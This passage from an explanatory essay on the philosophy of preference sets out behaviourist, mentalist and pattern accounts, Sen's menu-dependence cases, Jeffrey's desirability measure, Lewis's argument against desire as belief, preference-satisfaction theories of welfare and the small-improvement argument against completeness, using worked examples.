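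Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an especially strong version of the behaviourist view in "The case for mindless economics" (2008). According to Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. The game theorist Ken Binmore applies the same idea to utility. He calls it a fallacy to say that someone chooses X over Y because X has more utility, since the theorist gives X the higher number because the person chooses it.

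The best case for behaviourism is that it needs little psychology. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, adds that researchers have fruitfully applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and non-human primates. The formal model fits any consistent chooser, and tying it to one kind of mental process would narrow its use. A behaviourist also doesn't have to deny that people have minds. In Beck's example, an economist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, in the ordinary sense, while using "preference" as a technical term at work.

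### Preference as a mental state

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends the opposite view in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. He takes preferences to be total subjective comparative evaluations. "Total" means that the ranking takes account of everything the agent finds relevant. If Jill would enjoy the cinema more than a visit to her uncle, but goes to see him because he is lonely, her enjoyment gives only a partial ranking. She prefers the visit, and this preference, together with her beliefs, causes her to go.

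Dietrich and List offer a general argument for treating preferences and beliefs as real mental states. In a normal science, researchers provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Economics is a normal science, and the best theories of decision-making contain relations and functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs exist. Physicists reason this way about electrons, which they detect only by their traces. A theory can also be about more than its evidence, as when archaeologists study broken pots to draw conclusions about how people lived.

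A behaviourist can question the first step. When an agent's choices are perfectly consistent, her choice function fixes exactly one preference order, and the theory may not require anything beyond the choices. Dietrich and List concede that in this ideal case the dispute may be mainly metaphysical. They think it matters in practice when several explanations fit the same choices.

### Preference as a pattern

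Don Ross, a philosopher of economics, builds on Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern". Roughly, a pattern is real if describing it lets someone predict events with less information than a full list of details would require. A traffic jam, for example, can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and drivers can plan around it although it is not part of any car. On Ross's account, a preference is likewise a pattern in a person's dealings with prices, rules and other people, and need not match any single state inside her.

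Functionalists take the closely related view that a preference is defined by its role, which is to lead to choices in combination with beliefs. Different mechanisms can play that role in different agents. Dietrich and List's argument relies on a modest version of this idea, so their position is close to Ross's. The main difference is that they locate the preference in the agent.

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, describes preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causal bases. Fragility is also a disposition with different causal bases, since glass and dry biscuits both break easily but for different physical reasons. This account allows committees and animals to have preferences without having minds like ours, and Guala thinks it explains why economists are reluctant to say what preferences are. Erik Angner's *What Preferences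 Really Are* (2018) goes further and argues that economists need no explicit definition. On that view, Hausman's account of preferences as evaluations is one useful model of the theory.

The pattern account is attractive because it keeps most of behaviourism's generality while allowing that something underlies the choices. But it is less precise, because many patterns fit the same behaviour.

### The argument from belief

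In Shakespeare's play, Juliet takes a drug that makes her look dead. Romeo finds her, believes she has died, and drinks poison. Hausman uses this example to argue against behaviourism, and his argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Juliet is alive, so life with her is open to Romeo.
2. Romeo chooses death.
3. If preferring one option to another is just choosing it when both are open, Romeo prefers death to life with Juliet.
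4. Romeo does not prefer death to life with Juliet. He chooses it only because he thinks she is dead.
5. Therefore preferring is not just choosing.

Nobody disputes step 2, but behaviourists have replies to the other premises. They can object that step 4 uses "prefer" in its everyday sense, whereas economists use it as a technical term. This makes their position consistent, but the technical sense is a poor tool for prediction. Beck relays the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An economist who records a preference for wasabi will probably be wrong about what she eats next.

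Against step 3, behaviourists can say that a preference is what someone would choose in the right circumstances, which include having true beliefs. Romeo would choose Juliet if he knew she was alive. Guala objects that this brings back the psychological concepts that behaviourists wanted to eliminate. Behaviourists could try to define beliefs by behaviour too, but the same behaviour fits many pairs of beliefs and preferences. Romeo might kill himself because he wants Juliet and thinks she is dead, or because he wants to die even though he knows she is alive. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* describes a gambler who accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next coin flip will differ from the recent ones. Her bets alone do not rule out that she likes betting on change, though it is much more plausible that she believes the other side is due.

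Thoma's reply amounts to rejecting step 1. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) argues that theorists should describe options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs. Romeo believes his options are death and life without Juliet, and he chooses death. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism, because it mentions what agents believe but not what motivates them. Beck quotes her two conditions on how options are described. The description must be consistent with the agent's beliefs, if those beliefs are consistent with each other. It must also include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the agent's choice in some situation.

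Beck replies that the second condition reintroduces motives. The obvious reason a feature changes someone's choice is that she cares about it, so finding such features means finding out what motivates her. But an economist could find them by changing what people believe about the options and watching what they choose. She would then have the same information as a mentalist without making any claim about what causes the choices. Beck's point is a stronger objection to the idea that Thoma's method avoids information about motives than to behaviourism itself. Thoma's reply has a drawback, though. If one man drinks poison thinking that Juliet is dead and another does so knowing that she is alive, they have chosen from different menus, but an observer cannot tell this by watching them.

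Behaviourists could also ask Romeo which he would rather have and count his answer as a choice, since speaking is behaviour. But he would then be choosing between two sentences. To conclude from "I would rather live with Juliet" that he prefers living with her, we must assume that he understands the question and wants to answer truthfully. This assumption is often reasonable, but it is about a belief and a desire, so the argument still applies when speech is treated as choice.

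### Options nobody can choose

Even an agent with no false beliefs has preferences about things outside her control. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who may have preferred that Hillary Clinton be elected president in 2008, that Apple's share price double, or that no hurricane hit Puerto Rico. Marty can choose none of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a lottery ticket holder, who prefers winning to losing but cannot choose between them.

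Such preferences do a lot of work in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each ranks the four possible results in this order:

| Rank | What I do | What the other player does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 3 | Defect | Defect |
| 4 | Cooperate | Defect |

Defecting gets me my first-ranked result instead of my second if the other player cooperates, and my third instead of my fourth if the other player defects, so I defect. This explanation relies on my preferences over four results, although I can choose only between two actions. Beck uses the game to argue that preferences cannot be summaries of choices between the available options.

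A behaviourist can answer that I would choose the first result over the second if someone offered me both. When the results are sums of money, an experimenter can make that offer outside the game. The answer works less well for Marty's election, since an election that he decides alone is hardly an election, and he might refuse to decide it. The behaviourist also needs to explain what makes it true now that Marty would choose Clinton. If this is true because he is disposed to choose her, given certain beliefs, the behaviourist has arrived at something like Guala's account.

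### Whether preferences explain choices

People often say that someone ordered the vegetarian dish because she prefers vegetarian food. If her preference is her choice, this explanation seems circular, since it means she ordered the dish because she ordered it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on a view of explanation that behaviourists should reject. On a unificationist view, we explain events by bringing many of them under a few general patterns. Her order is then part of a pattern that also covers what she buys and cooks. This answers the charge of circularity but does not show that the pattern causes anything.

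Some defenders of behaviourism also look for causes, using the idea that one event causes another if changing only the first would change the second. Beck tests this idea on a woman who chooses coffee over tea, and then a coin flip for coffee over a coin flip for tea. If something made her hand slip so that she took the tea, while everything else about her stayed the same, we would have no reason to expect her second choice to change. Both choices seem to come from something else, which a mentalist will say is her preference for coffee.

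Vredenburgh (2024), in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, defends a more limited causal claim. Behavioural preferences can explain well when different underlying mechanisms could produce them, when the agent's own contribution cannot be separated from that of her environment, and when the environment is an important cause of what she does. This seems reasonable for a shopper whose purchases depend heavily on a supermarket's shelf layout, but it would help less with someone who crosses a city for a particular kind of tea.

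Mentalists also have difficulty explaining choices. Thoma describes someone who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent order, a theorist must rank options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting" and "tea before a meeting". But on the first day she need not have thought about meetings at all, and her desire for the taste of coffee explains her choice. Thoma concludes that the detailed preferences in decision theory are best read as summaries of choices, from which we can infer the simpler desires that explain them.

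Beck answers that a functionalist can count the whole mechanism as the preference, including the part that responds to meetings and is idle on the first day. Christopher Clarke argued in 2020 that this kind of view tends to reduce to claims about inputs and outputs. Beck illustrates the idea with social norms. Game theorists say that people have a conditional preference for following a norm, provided they expect others to follow it and to expect the same of them. A behaviourist can say instead that people follow the norm when they have these expectations. The two statements are very close, and since both mention expectations, neither is behaviourist in Samuelson's sense.

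### Menus that change the choice

Sen described two cases in which a sensible person's choice between the same two things depends on what else is available. In one, a polite guest takes nothing when only one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. In the other, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to come home for tea, but would have declined if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine.

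| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Apple 1, nothing | Nothing |
| Apple 1, apple 2, nothing | Apple 1 |
| Tea, leave | Tea |
| Tea, cocaine, leave | Leave |

Both people violate the Weak Axiom. The guest chooses apple 1 over taking nothing from one menu, and taking nothing over apple 1 from another. The person visiting an acquaintance does the same with tea and leaving. No preference order over apples, drinks and leaving fits these choices.

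For a mentalist, the cases have different explanations. The guest likes apples and dislikes being greedy, and the two conflict only when one apple is left. The visitor learns from the menu. Tea tastes the same, but the offer of cocaine changes his beliefs about his host and about what might happen that afternoon. His case is therefore another instance of the argument from belief, while the guest could know everything about the apples in advance and still choose as she does.

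Choices alone may not show which explanation of them is right. Dietrich and List discuss a case in which a guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. He may care about politeness for its own sake, want his host's approval, or be following a rule that limits what he takes, whatever he prefers. These hypotheses can all fit every choice he makes at the table, but they may predict different answers if he were asked, or different choices if nobody could see him. Dietrich and List conclude that economists should look for such evidence. A behaviourist can accept evidence about what the guest takes in private, since it consists of choices, but has to explain why his own account should count for less.

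### The limits of redescription

The standard reply to Sen's cases is to describe the options more fully. Taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two, and tea with a host who offers cocaine is different from tea with one who doesn't. Once the descriptions include these differences, the guest can consistently prefer one of two apples to nothing, and nothing to the last apple. All three accounts can use this reply.

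If there are no limits on redescription, however, any set of choices can be made consistent. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea, which is a cycle. We could distinguish "tea when the alternative is coffee" from "tea when the alternative is cocoa", and do the same for the other drinks. There are now six options, and each appears in only one choice, so the cycle is gone. The same method works for any choices. We can label every option with the menu it comes from, then give 1 to each labelled option that the agent chooses and 0 to each that she rejects. Whatever she does, she maximizes these numbers, so the Weak Axiom no longer excludes anything.

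A useful theory therefore needs a rule about which differences count. Under Thoma's second condition, differences count if they affect choice. Read literally, this may include too much, because the available alternatives also affect what the tea drinker picks. The philosopher John Broome proposed that we distinguish two outcomes only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness passes this test, and the mere presence of cocoa presumably fails it. But to apply the test we need a view about which preferences are rational, which we can't get from a record of choices alone. Beck cites Roberto Fumagalli's proposal to count a difference only if there is evidence that the agent's preferences track it. Mentalists can draw on many kinds of evidence for this, including what the agent says. Behaviourists can use only more choices, and they must describe the options in those choices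 too.

### What each account makes of completeness

If preferences are summaries of the choices someone has actually made, they are very incomplete. Ann has never faced most pairs of options, so her choices reveal nothing about them. These gaps exist because nobody has offered her those pairs, not because she finds the options hard to compare. Behaviourists avoid the gaps by asking what she would choose if she had to. Completeness is then nearly automatic, even for someone like Border, who may have no feeling about how Cork compares with Ayr.

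Redescribing the options undermines this easy route to completeness. The basket cannot contain both one apple and two, so "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" can never be on the same menu, and no forced choice compares them directly. A behaviourist who uses these descriptions to make the guest's choices consistent must either leave such pairs unranked or appeal to choices that nobody could face.

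For a mentalist, completeness is the substantive claim that Ann has an evaluation that relates every pair of options, including pairs she has never thought about and pairs that differ in many respects she cares about. She can choose between two options without ranking them, as people do when they toss a coin, so her choosing Cork is weak evidence that she ranks it at least as high as Ayr. Border's report of his feelings is evidence too, although he could be wrong about his own evaluations.

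On the pattern account, whether an agent has a preferential gap or is indifferent depends on which model best fits her behaviour as a whole. If the sweetening test points to a gap between Ann's Fabergé egg and her wedding album, a model with a preferential gap captures a regularity that a model with indifference misses. If she has only faced the original pair, both models fit equally well, and there may not yet be a pattern to make either one right.

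## Preference, desire and judgments of value

Nora, an actor, has been offered a year-long tour with a theatre company and a job teaching drama at the school in her home town, and she can take only one. She wants the tour because she loves performing. She also wants the teaching job, because she likes children and would live near her father. She prefers the tour. But she thinks it would be better if she taught, since the company could easily find another actor and the school has failed to find another teacher.

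A desire has a single object. If we know only that Nora wants the tour, we don't know how she ranks it against anything else. She can also want both jobs, although she can't have both. A preference compares two options, and she can't strictly prefer each job to the other. People can prefer one thing to another without wanting either, as a patient might prefer a tablet to an injection. A judgment of value is a belief about which option is better. Nora's judgment would be false if the school had found another teacher that morning, whichever job she preferred.

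"Better" can mean several things. Nora is thinking of everyone the decision affects, and she could reach a different answer if she asked which job would be better for her.

### Preference as a total evaluation

Hausman bases his definition of preference as a total evaluation on how economists use preferences. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, points out that economists assume people never choose an option when they know they could have one they prefer. This assumption can hold only if preferences are total. If Nora taught because of a promise she had made to the school, but her ranking left out that promise, her ranking would not determine her choice.

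On this view, her judgment that teaching would be better is one consideration among several, and her love of performing outweighs it. She can therefore prefer the tour and judge teaching better without contradicting herself. The case becomes harder if her judgment is total too. Suppose she weighs everything she cares about, including her own pleasure, judges teaching better, and then signs the tour contract on impulse. Hausman's definition ties preference both to the considerations she regards as relevant, which favour teaching, and to her choice, which is the tour, so it doesn't tell us which job she prefers. He could reply that the economists' assumptions are idealizations and that weak-willed people don't fit them.

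Total evaluations are also hard for an agent to make. In Hausman's example, whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, whether he is on a diet and whether the ice cream might drip on his suit. To have consistent preferences, Jack would have to rank complete states of the world, which differ in all these respects and many more. Angner objected that this commits economists to a theory of how people weigh so many considerations. Hausman answers that there is no such theory, because people can't weigh them all. He thinks complete preferences are a reasonable approximation when the options are few and familiar, as when someone has narrowed her search for a car to a short list. So even if preferring means deliberately weighing everything, real people's preferences are not, in general, complete.

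### Sen on commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected to economists' use of a single ranking to represent both what a person chooses and what is good for her. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. Suppose Nora takes a teaching job instead of going on tour. If she does so because the thought of pupils without a teacher would make her miserable, she acts from sympathy, and her choice still serves her own welfare. If she expects to be happier on tour, even allowing for her distress about the pupils, but teaches because she thinks she ought to, she acts from commitment. In that case, an economist would be wrong to infer from her choice that teaching made her better off.

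Sen concluded that one preference ranking is not enough to describe such a person. He suggested that people also rank the rankings themselves, so Nora might act on one ranking while wishing she acted on another.

Hausman agrees that what a person prefers can differ from what is good for her. In his example, Abigail prefers that the Republicans win the Senate, although she rightly believes that the result will not affect her interests, or even that a Democratic Senate would be better for her. But he rejects Sen's remedy and argues in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (Hausman 2005) that economists should keep one notion of preference and study the factors that determine it. If Nora teaches out of commitment, against her own welfare, she still prefers to teach, all things considered.

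Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "preference", since Sen and Hausman both deny that choosing something shows it to be good for the chooser. Hausman's usage makes prediction simpler, because an economist who knows Nora's preferences and beliefs can work out what she will do. But it also makes "she did what she preferred" true whether she acted from duty, self-interest or spite, so explaining why she has the preference still requires Sen's distinctions. Sen's objection is stronger if some commitments lead people to act without ranking their options. Nora might keep a promise to the school without ever comparing the two jobs, and Hausman would have to say that the promise itself made her rank teaching first.

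### Jeffrey's measure of desirability

Nora doesn't know how either job will turn out. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that gives a desirability to any proposition an agent thinks possible, such as "Nora goes on the tour". It is the average value of the ways in which the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) states the formula as

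V(A) = the sum, over all i, of P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ).

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one is true, and P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of Sᵢ given A. Suppose Nora thinks that if she goes, the tour has a 70% chance of being a success, which she values at 10, and is otherwise worth 0. If she teaches, she has an even chance of a class she likes, worth 8, or a difficult one, worth 4. Then

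V(tour) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and V(teaching) = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.

She prefers the tour. If she hears that tickets are selling badly and lowers her estimate of the chance of success to 50%, the tour's desirability drops to 5 and she prefers to teach, although she values each outcome the same as before.

Leonard Savage, another founder of decision theory, suggested to Jeffrey that desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. A proposition that is bound to be true, such as "Nora goes on the tour or she doesn't", is no news, so Jeffrey gave it a desirability of zero and measured other desirabilities from that neutral point. Suppose Nora will take exactly one of the jobs and thinks each equally likely. On the numbers above, the neutral point is halfway between 6 and 7, so the tour's desirability is 0.5. If she becomes 90% sure that she will tour, the neutral point rises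 to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.9, and the tour's desirability falls to 0.1. If she were certain, it would be zero.

Jeffrey accepted the consequence that nobody can desire what she already believes to be true. This sounds odd, since Nora may still want to be on tour when she is on tour. It makes more sense if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day won't be excited to learn that she will, though she would be devastated to learn that she won't.

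### Wanting p and preferring p to not-p

If propositions have desirabilities, we can try to define desire in terms of preference by saying that someone wants p if and only if she prefers p to not-p. Philosophers have tried to define "good" in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1919 definition on which a thing is good if it is better than its negation. In *Blumberg and Hawthorne on weakening desire*, Schwarz recalls expressing sympathy for such an analysis of desire, in which the values of p and not-p are averages weighted by the agent's own probabilities.

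Nora is a counterexample. She will take exactly one of the jobs, so for her, not teaching means touring. Since she prefers touring, the definition implies that she doesn't want to teach. More generally, it implies that nobody can want both of two options when exactly one of them has to happen, but people in Nora's position often want both.

A defender can distinguish wanting something on balance from wanting it in some respect. Nora prefers teaching to not teaching as far as living near her father goes, and this partial preference could be her desire to teach. But almost anything is better than its negation in some respect. Having a tooth out might get her an afternoon off work, yet she needn't have any desire to have it out. The definition would need to specify which respects count, and "the ones that make her want it" would be circular.

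Combinations of desires cause a different problem. Blumberg and Hawthorne, in a 2022 paper that Schwarz discusses, claim that if Bill wants Ann to attend an event and wants Carol to attend, then he wants Ann or Carol to attend. The definition doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a guest who came without the other would be miserable:

| Who attends | Probability | Value to Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 6 |
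| Only Ann | 20% | 0 |
| Only Carol | 20% | 0 |
| Neither | 20% | 7 |

If Ann attends, the average value is (0.4 × 6) / 0.6 = 4. If she doesn't, it is (0.2 × 7) / 0.4 = 3.5. So Bill wants Ann to attend, and by the same calculation he wants Carol to attend. But if at least one of them attends, the average is (0.4 × 6) / 0.8 = 3, and if neither attends, the value is 7. So the definition also implies that he doesn't want at least one of them to attend.

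Blumberg and Hawthorne consider this sort of result a serious problem. It seems less serious here, since Bill wants Ann there largely because Carol would probably come too. The example of Nora is harder to answer because her desire to teach is not conditional.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Perhaps desire is more closely related to judgments of value than to preference. David Hume held that no belief rationally requires a desire. One way to oppose him is to say that a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. In 1988 David Lewis called this thesis "Desire as Belief" and argued that it conflicts with standard decision theory. Write Å ("A-halo") for the proposition that A is good, and measure desirability on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis is that, for every proposition A and every rational agent,

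V(A) = P(Å).

If Nora is 60% sure that going on the tour would be good, the desirability of going should be 0.6. Lewis gave a simpler version of his argument in 1996.

1. The equation has to hold whatever a rational agent learns. If Nora learns A, her new probability for Å is P(Å | A), so the new desirability of A must be P(Å | A) too.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* calls this assumption Invariance.
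3. Therefore the desirability of A equals both P(Å) and P(Å | A), and these two probabilities are equal. Whether A is true is no evidence about whether A is good.
4. This equality does not survive ordinary learning. Let A be "Nora goes on the tour". Suppose she gives A and Å a probability of 50% each and treats them as independent, so that each of the four combinations of true and false has 25%. Then she learns that at least one of the two is true. That rules out one combination and leaves the other three with a third each. Now P(Å) = 2/3, but P(Å | A) is still 1/2.

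An agent who satisfies the equation before receiving this news must violate it afterwards, unless she departs from the standard rules for updating probabilities. Lewis saw no fault in those rules, so he rejected the equation.

Nora is unlikely to be told that either she will go on the tour or it would be good if she did. But other evidence has the same effect if it makes Å more probable only in the cases where she stays at home. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, add that weakening the equation, for example by requiring only that the two sides be nearly equal, doesn't help, because they can end up far apart. If A and Å start at 10% each, that either-or news raises P(Å) to about 53% and leaves P(Å | A) at 10%.

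### Replies to Lewis

Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but argue that it doesn't cover every case. Lewis assumed that Å is one fixed proposition for everybody. If Å depends on the agent's state of mind, it can change when her beliefs change, and step 4 no longer gives a refutation. Some familiar moral theories allow this kind of dependence. On a simple subjectivist theory, Nora's statement "the tour is good" means that she approves of the tour. Many consequentialists hold that the right option for an agent is the one with the highest expected goodness by her own estimate, which changes with her evidence.

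Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy. If we may pick a new Å for each state of mind, we can nearly always find some proposition with the right probability, but nothing makes it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that the moral theories give independent reasons for choosing Å. They also face a problem about disagreement, because if Nora says the tour is good and her father says it isn't, the subjectivist has to say that each is reporting an attitude and neither contradicts the other. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. Their reply to Lewis preserves a necessary link between desire and some belief, but for the subjectivist that belief is about Nora's own attitudes, which is much less than Lewis's opponents hoped for.

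*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects step 2 instead. On Jeffrey's scale, the tour became less desirable as Nora grew more certain of going, so Invariance is false in the theory that Lewis used. But Lewis argued for Invariance by considering a possibility described so fully that the description includes what is good. Nora's opinions about goodness can't affect how she values that possibility, because the description already specifies what is good.

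That argument requires possibilities that describe their own goodness. According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Richard Bradley and Christian List showed in 2009 how to avoid them. In their framework, one part of each possibility settles all the ordinary facts, and the other settles which of those facts are good. "It is good that Nora goes on the tour" is then a proposition, but "it is good that it is good that Nora goes on the tour" is not. The equation can hold for every factual proposition without requiring the agent to satisfy Invariance.

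Without Invariance, the desirability of an option can change just because the agent becomes surer that it will happen. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* argues that this is harmless, because only the neutral point has moved. When Nora became 90% sure of touring, the tour fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and teaching fell from −0.5 to −0.9, so the tour stayed one point ahead. This answer is convincing if the numbers only represent a ranking, but someone who thinks that degrees of goodness are basic facts won't accept it.

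Even if Lewis's argument fails, the equation has a simpler defect. Suppose two friends fall overboard, and you are 95% sure that it would be good to save the first. The equation gives her rescue a desirability of 0.95. You might reasonably find saving both twice as desirable, in the sense that you would be indifferent between saving her for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. But then the probability that saving both is good would have to be 1.9, which is impossible. The equation includes only the categories good and not good, so it can't represent one good outcome as much better than another.

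Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this defect by proposing instead that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects it to be good, where goodness comes in degrees. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* shows that this thesis is consistent with standard decision theory, as long as the content of propositions about value isn't fixed. So this defence also needs something like the flexibility that Hájek and Pettit use.

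Some philosophers hoped to escape Lewis's proof by switching to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about instead of what it is evidence for. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that versions of the proof can still be constructed on most formulations of that theory. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that the proof is unsound because it needs an assumption that Lewis's own principles refute.

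Whether Nora is irrational depends on what "good" means in these theses. If it means good for everyone affected, and she expects teaching to do more good, Broome's thesis requires her to prefer teaching. But the formal results allow other readings, including one on which a thing is good to the extent that it would satisfy her own considered desires. On that reading, her preference for the tour may be rational. The proofs concern which combinations of belief and desire are consistent, not which kind of goodness a rational person has to care about.

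### When satisfying a preference does no good

Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that few of them would count every preference, and a slightly changed version of Nora's case can show why.

Suppose she joins the tour because she believes the company is solvent, when it is about to go bankrupt and won't pay her. She gets the job she preferred and is worse off for it. One could reply that she really preferred a tour with a solvent company, and didn't get that. But she might also be wrong about what touring is like. If she gets exactly the life she had in mind and hates it, an unsatisfied preference about the tour can't explain why she is worse off.

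Self-sacrifice is a problem for the view that welfare is the satisfaction of total preferences, even when the agent knows all the facts. If Nora teaches out of commitment, then on Hausman's account she prefers to teach. On this view of welfare, teaching would therefore also be best for her, and nobody could knowingly give up some of her own welfare for someone else.

People also adapt their preferences to what they can get. Everyone around Nora might have told her since childhood that acting was not for girls, until she stopped wanting to act. If she now prefers teaching, becomes a teacher and is content, many people would still say that she has missed something. If satisfied preferences were all that mattered, her neighbours could have improved her life as much by discouraging her as by helping her to act.

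The usual defence is to count only preferences that pass some test. One version counts the preferences a person would have if she were fully informed, which deals with the case of the bankrupt company. But full information can change what a person needs. A fully informed Nora wouldn't want a map of the cities on the tour, but the actual Nora would benefit from one. Defenders therefore ask what the informed Nora would want for the actual Nora.

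Information doesn't help with self-sacrifice or adaptation, since Nora may know all the relevant facts in both cases. Defenders instead "launder" preferences, excluding some because of their content or origin. They can exclude preferences about other people's lives, but then have to decide whether Nora's wish to be near her father is about his life or hers. Excluding every adapted preference would go too far, because someone who can't sing, and sensibly stops wanting to be an opera singer, is no worse off for having changed her mind. We seem to need a view about which opportunities a person ought to have had to distinguish this case from Nora's giving up acting, and then we can no longer determine what is good for someone from her preferences alone.

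Hausman's 2012 book takes the more modest position that preferences are evidence about welfare but don't constitute it. The evidence is good when a person is choosing for her own benefit and is a good judge of the options. Someone buying shoes often meets both conditions. Nora doesn't meet the first if she is teaching from a sense of duty, or the second if she has never spent a week on tour.

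## Options that resist ranking

Leah is about to leave school and could become a lawyer or a professional clarinettist. She has thought about both careers for months and prefers neither. The philosopher Joseph Raz used a choice between these two careers to argue that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. His argument is about which option is better, and people can prefer an option they think is worse. Nora, for example, prefers touring to teaching, although she thinks teaching would be better. An argument like Raz's, but about preferences, is the best-known challenge to completeness.

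### The small-improvement argument

Call the legal career L and the musical one M. L+ is the same legal career with another $1,000 a year.

1. Leah does not strictly prefer L to M or M to L.
2. She strictly prefers L+ to L.
3. She does not strictly prefer L+ to M.
4. If she were indifferent between L and M, she would strictly prefer L+ to M.
5. So she is not indifferent between L and M, and since she prefers neither, she has a preferential gap.

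Step 4 repeats the sweetening test and relies on transitivity. If L ~ M held but L+ ≻ M did not, then L ≽ L+ would follow, which contradicts premise 2.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at such an argument in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Raz and others later replaced "preferred" with "better". The argument then concludes that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, which is a claim about the careers rather than about Leah's preferences.

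Premise 2 looks safe, but someone could object that the extra $1,000 makes L+ a better legal career without making it a better career. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies by comparing a career in public-interest law with one in corporate law. If neither is the better legal career, paying the public-interest lawyer slightly more need not make hers better. In the version of the argument about preferences, Premise 2 requires only that Leah like having more money.

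Premise 3 allows that Leah might well choose law for a million dollars a year, because the argument needs only one improvement that fails to make law better than music. Chang also gives a version that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular raise. If the legal salary is low enough, music is better, and if it is high enough, law is better. Suppose that a single dollar can never take law from being worse than music to being better. Then, as the salary rises dollar by dollar, law must at some point be neither better nor worse. The two can't be exactly equal at that point. If they were equal at $80,000, law would be worse at $79,999.50 and better at $80,000.50, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better. Someone who believes in an exact ranking will deny the assumption about the dollar, because on an exact ranking a dollar can make that difference near a tie.

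Leah's reports in premises 1 and 3 could also be mistaken, or there might be no definite truth for her to report. Step 4 fails if indifference is not transitive. These weak points have led to rival explanations of cases like hers.

### Ignorance of a definite ranking

Perhaps one career is better and Leah can't tell which. The small-improvement argument works best with very different options, and those are the hardest to compare. If law might be better or worse than music by a wide margin, an extra $1,000 won't settle which is better. Some philosophers also argue from language that, for any comparative such as "taller" or "better", one of two things must be at least as tall or as good as the other.

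Chang replies with the case of someone who tastes a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. Since the question is only which drink tastes better to her, she doesn't seem to be missing any fact. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee might fade by the time she tastes the tea, so Chang replaced the drinks with two dresses hanging side by side.

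A defender of the ignorance view can concede the case of the drinks but argue that careers are different, because Leah has no special authority about which career is better. For such cases, Chang imagines a committee comparing the philosophical talent that two candidates, Aye and Bea, have shown in their writings. After reading everything and consulting widely, the members conclude that neither has shown more talent, and they believe the evidence supports this conclusion rather than leaving the question unresolved. If such verdicts are common, anyone who thinks they are all wrong should explain why people keep making the mistake. This reply is weaker than the one about drinks, because a careful committee can still overlook a small difference.

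The ignorance view also has trouble explaining preferences, because someone who doesn't know which option is better can still weigh the possibilities. If Leah thought that law was equally likely to be better or worse than music, by an amount worth $20,000 a year either way, the possibilities would balance, and adding a guaranteed $1,000 to law should make her prefer it. So uncertainty about value doesn't by itself explain premise 3. A defender of the view has to say that Leah is ignorant of her own preference, or that she weighs the possibilities badly.

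### Limited discrimination

Luce also discussed people who cannot detect small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with 1,000 cups of coffee. The first cup contains no sugar, and each cup after it contains one more grain than the one before, up to 999. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker might be indifferent between each pair of neighbours yet strictly prefer the first cup to the last.

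Suppose that she dislikes sugar and can taste only differences of at least 10 grains. She is indifferent between 0 and 8 grains, and between 8 and 16, but prefers 0 to 16. Her indifference is therefore intransitive, like that of Rubinstein's man who can't tell close numbers apart, but her preferences have no gaps. If L is 16 grains, L+ is 0 and M is 8, premises 1 to 3 are true and step 4 fails.

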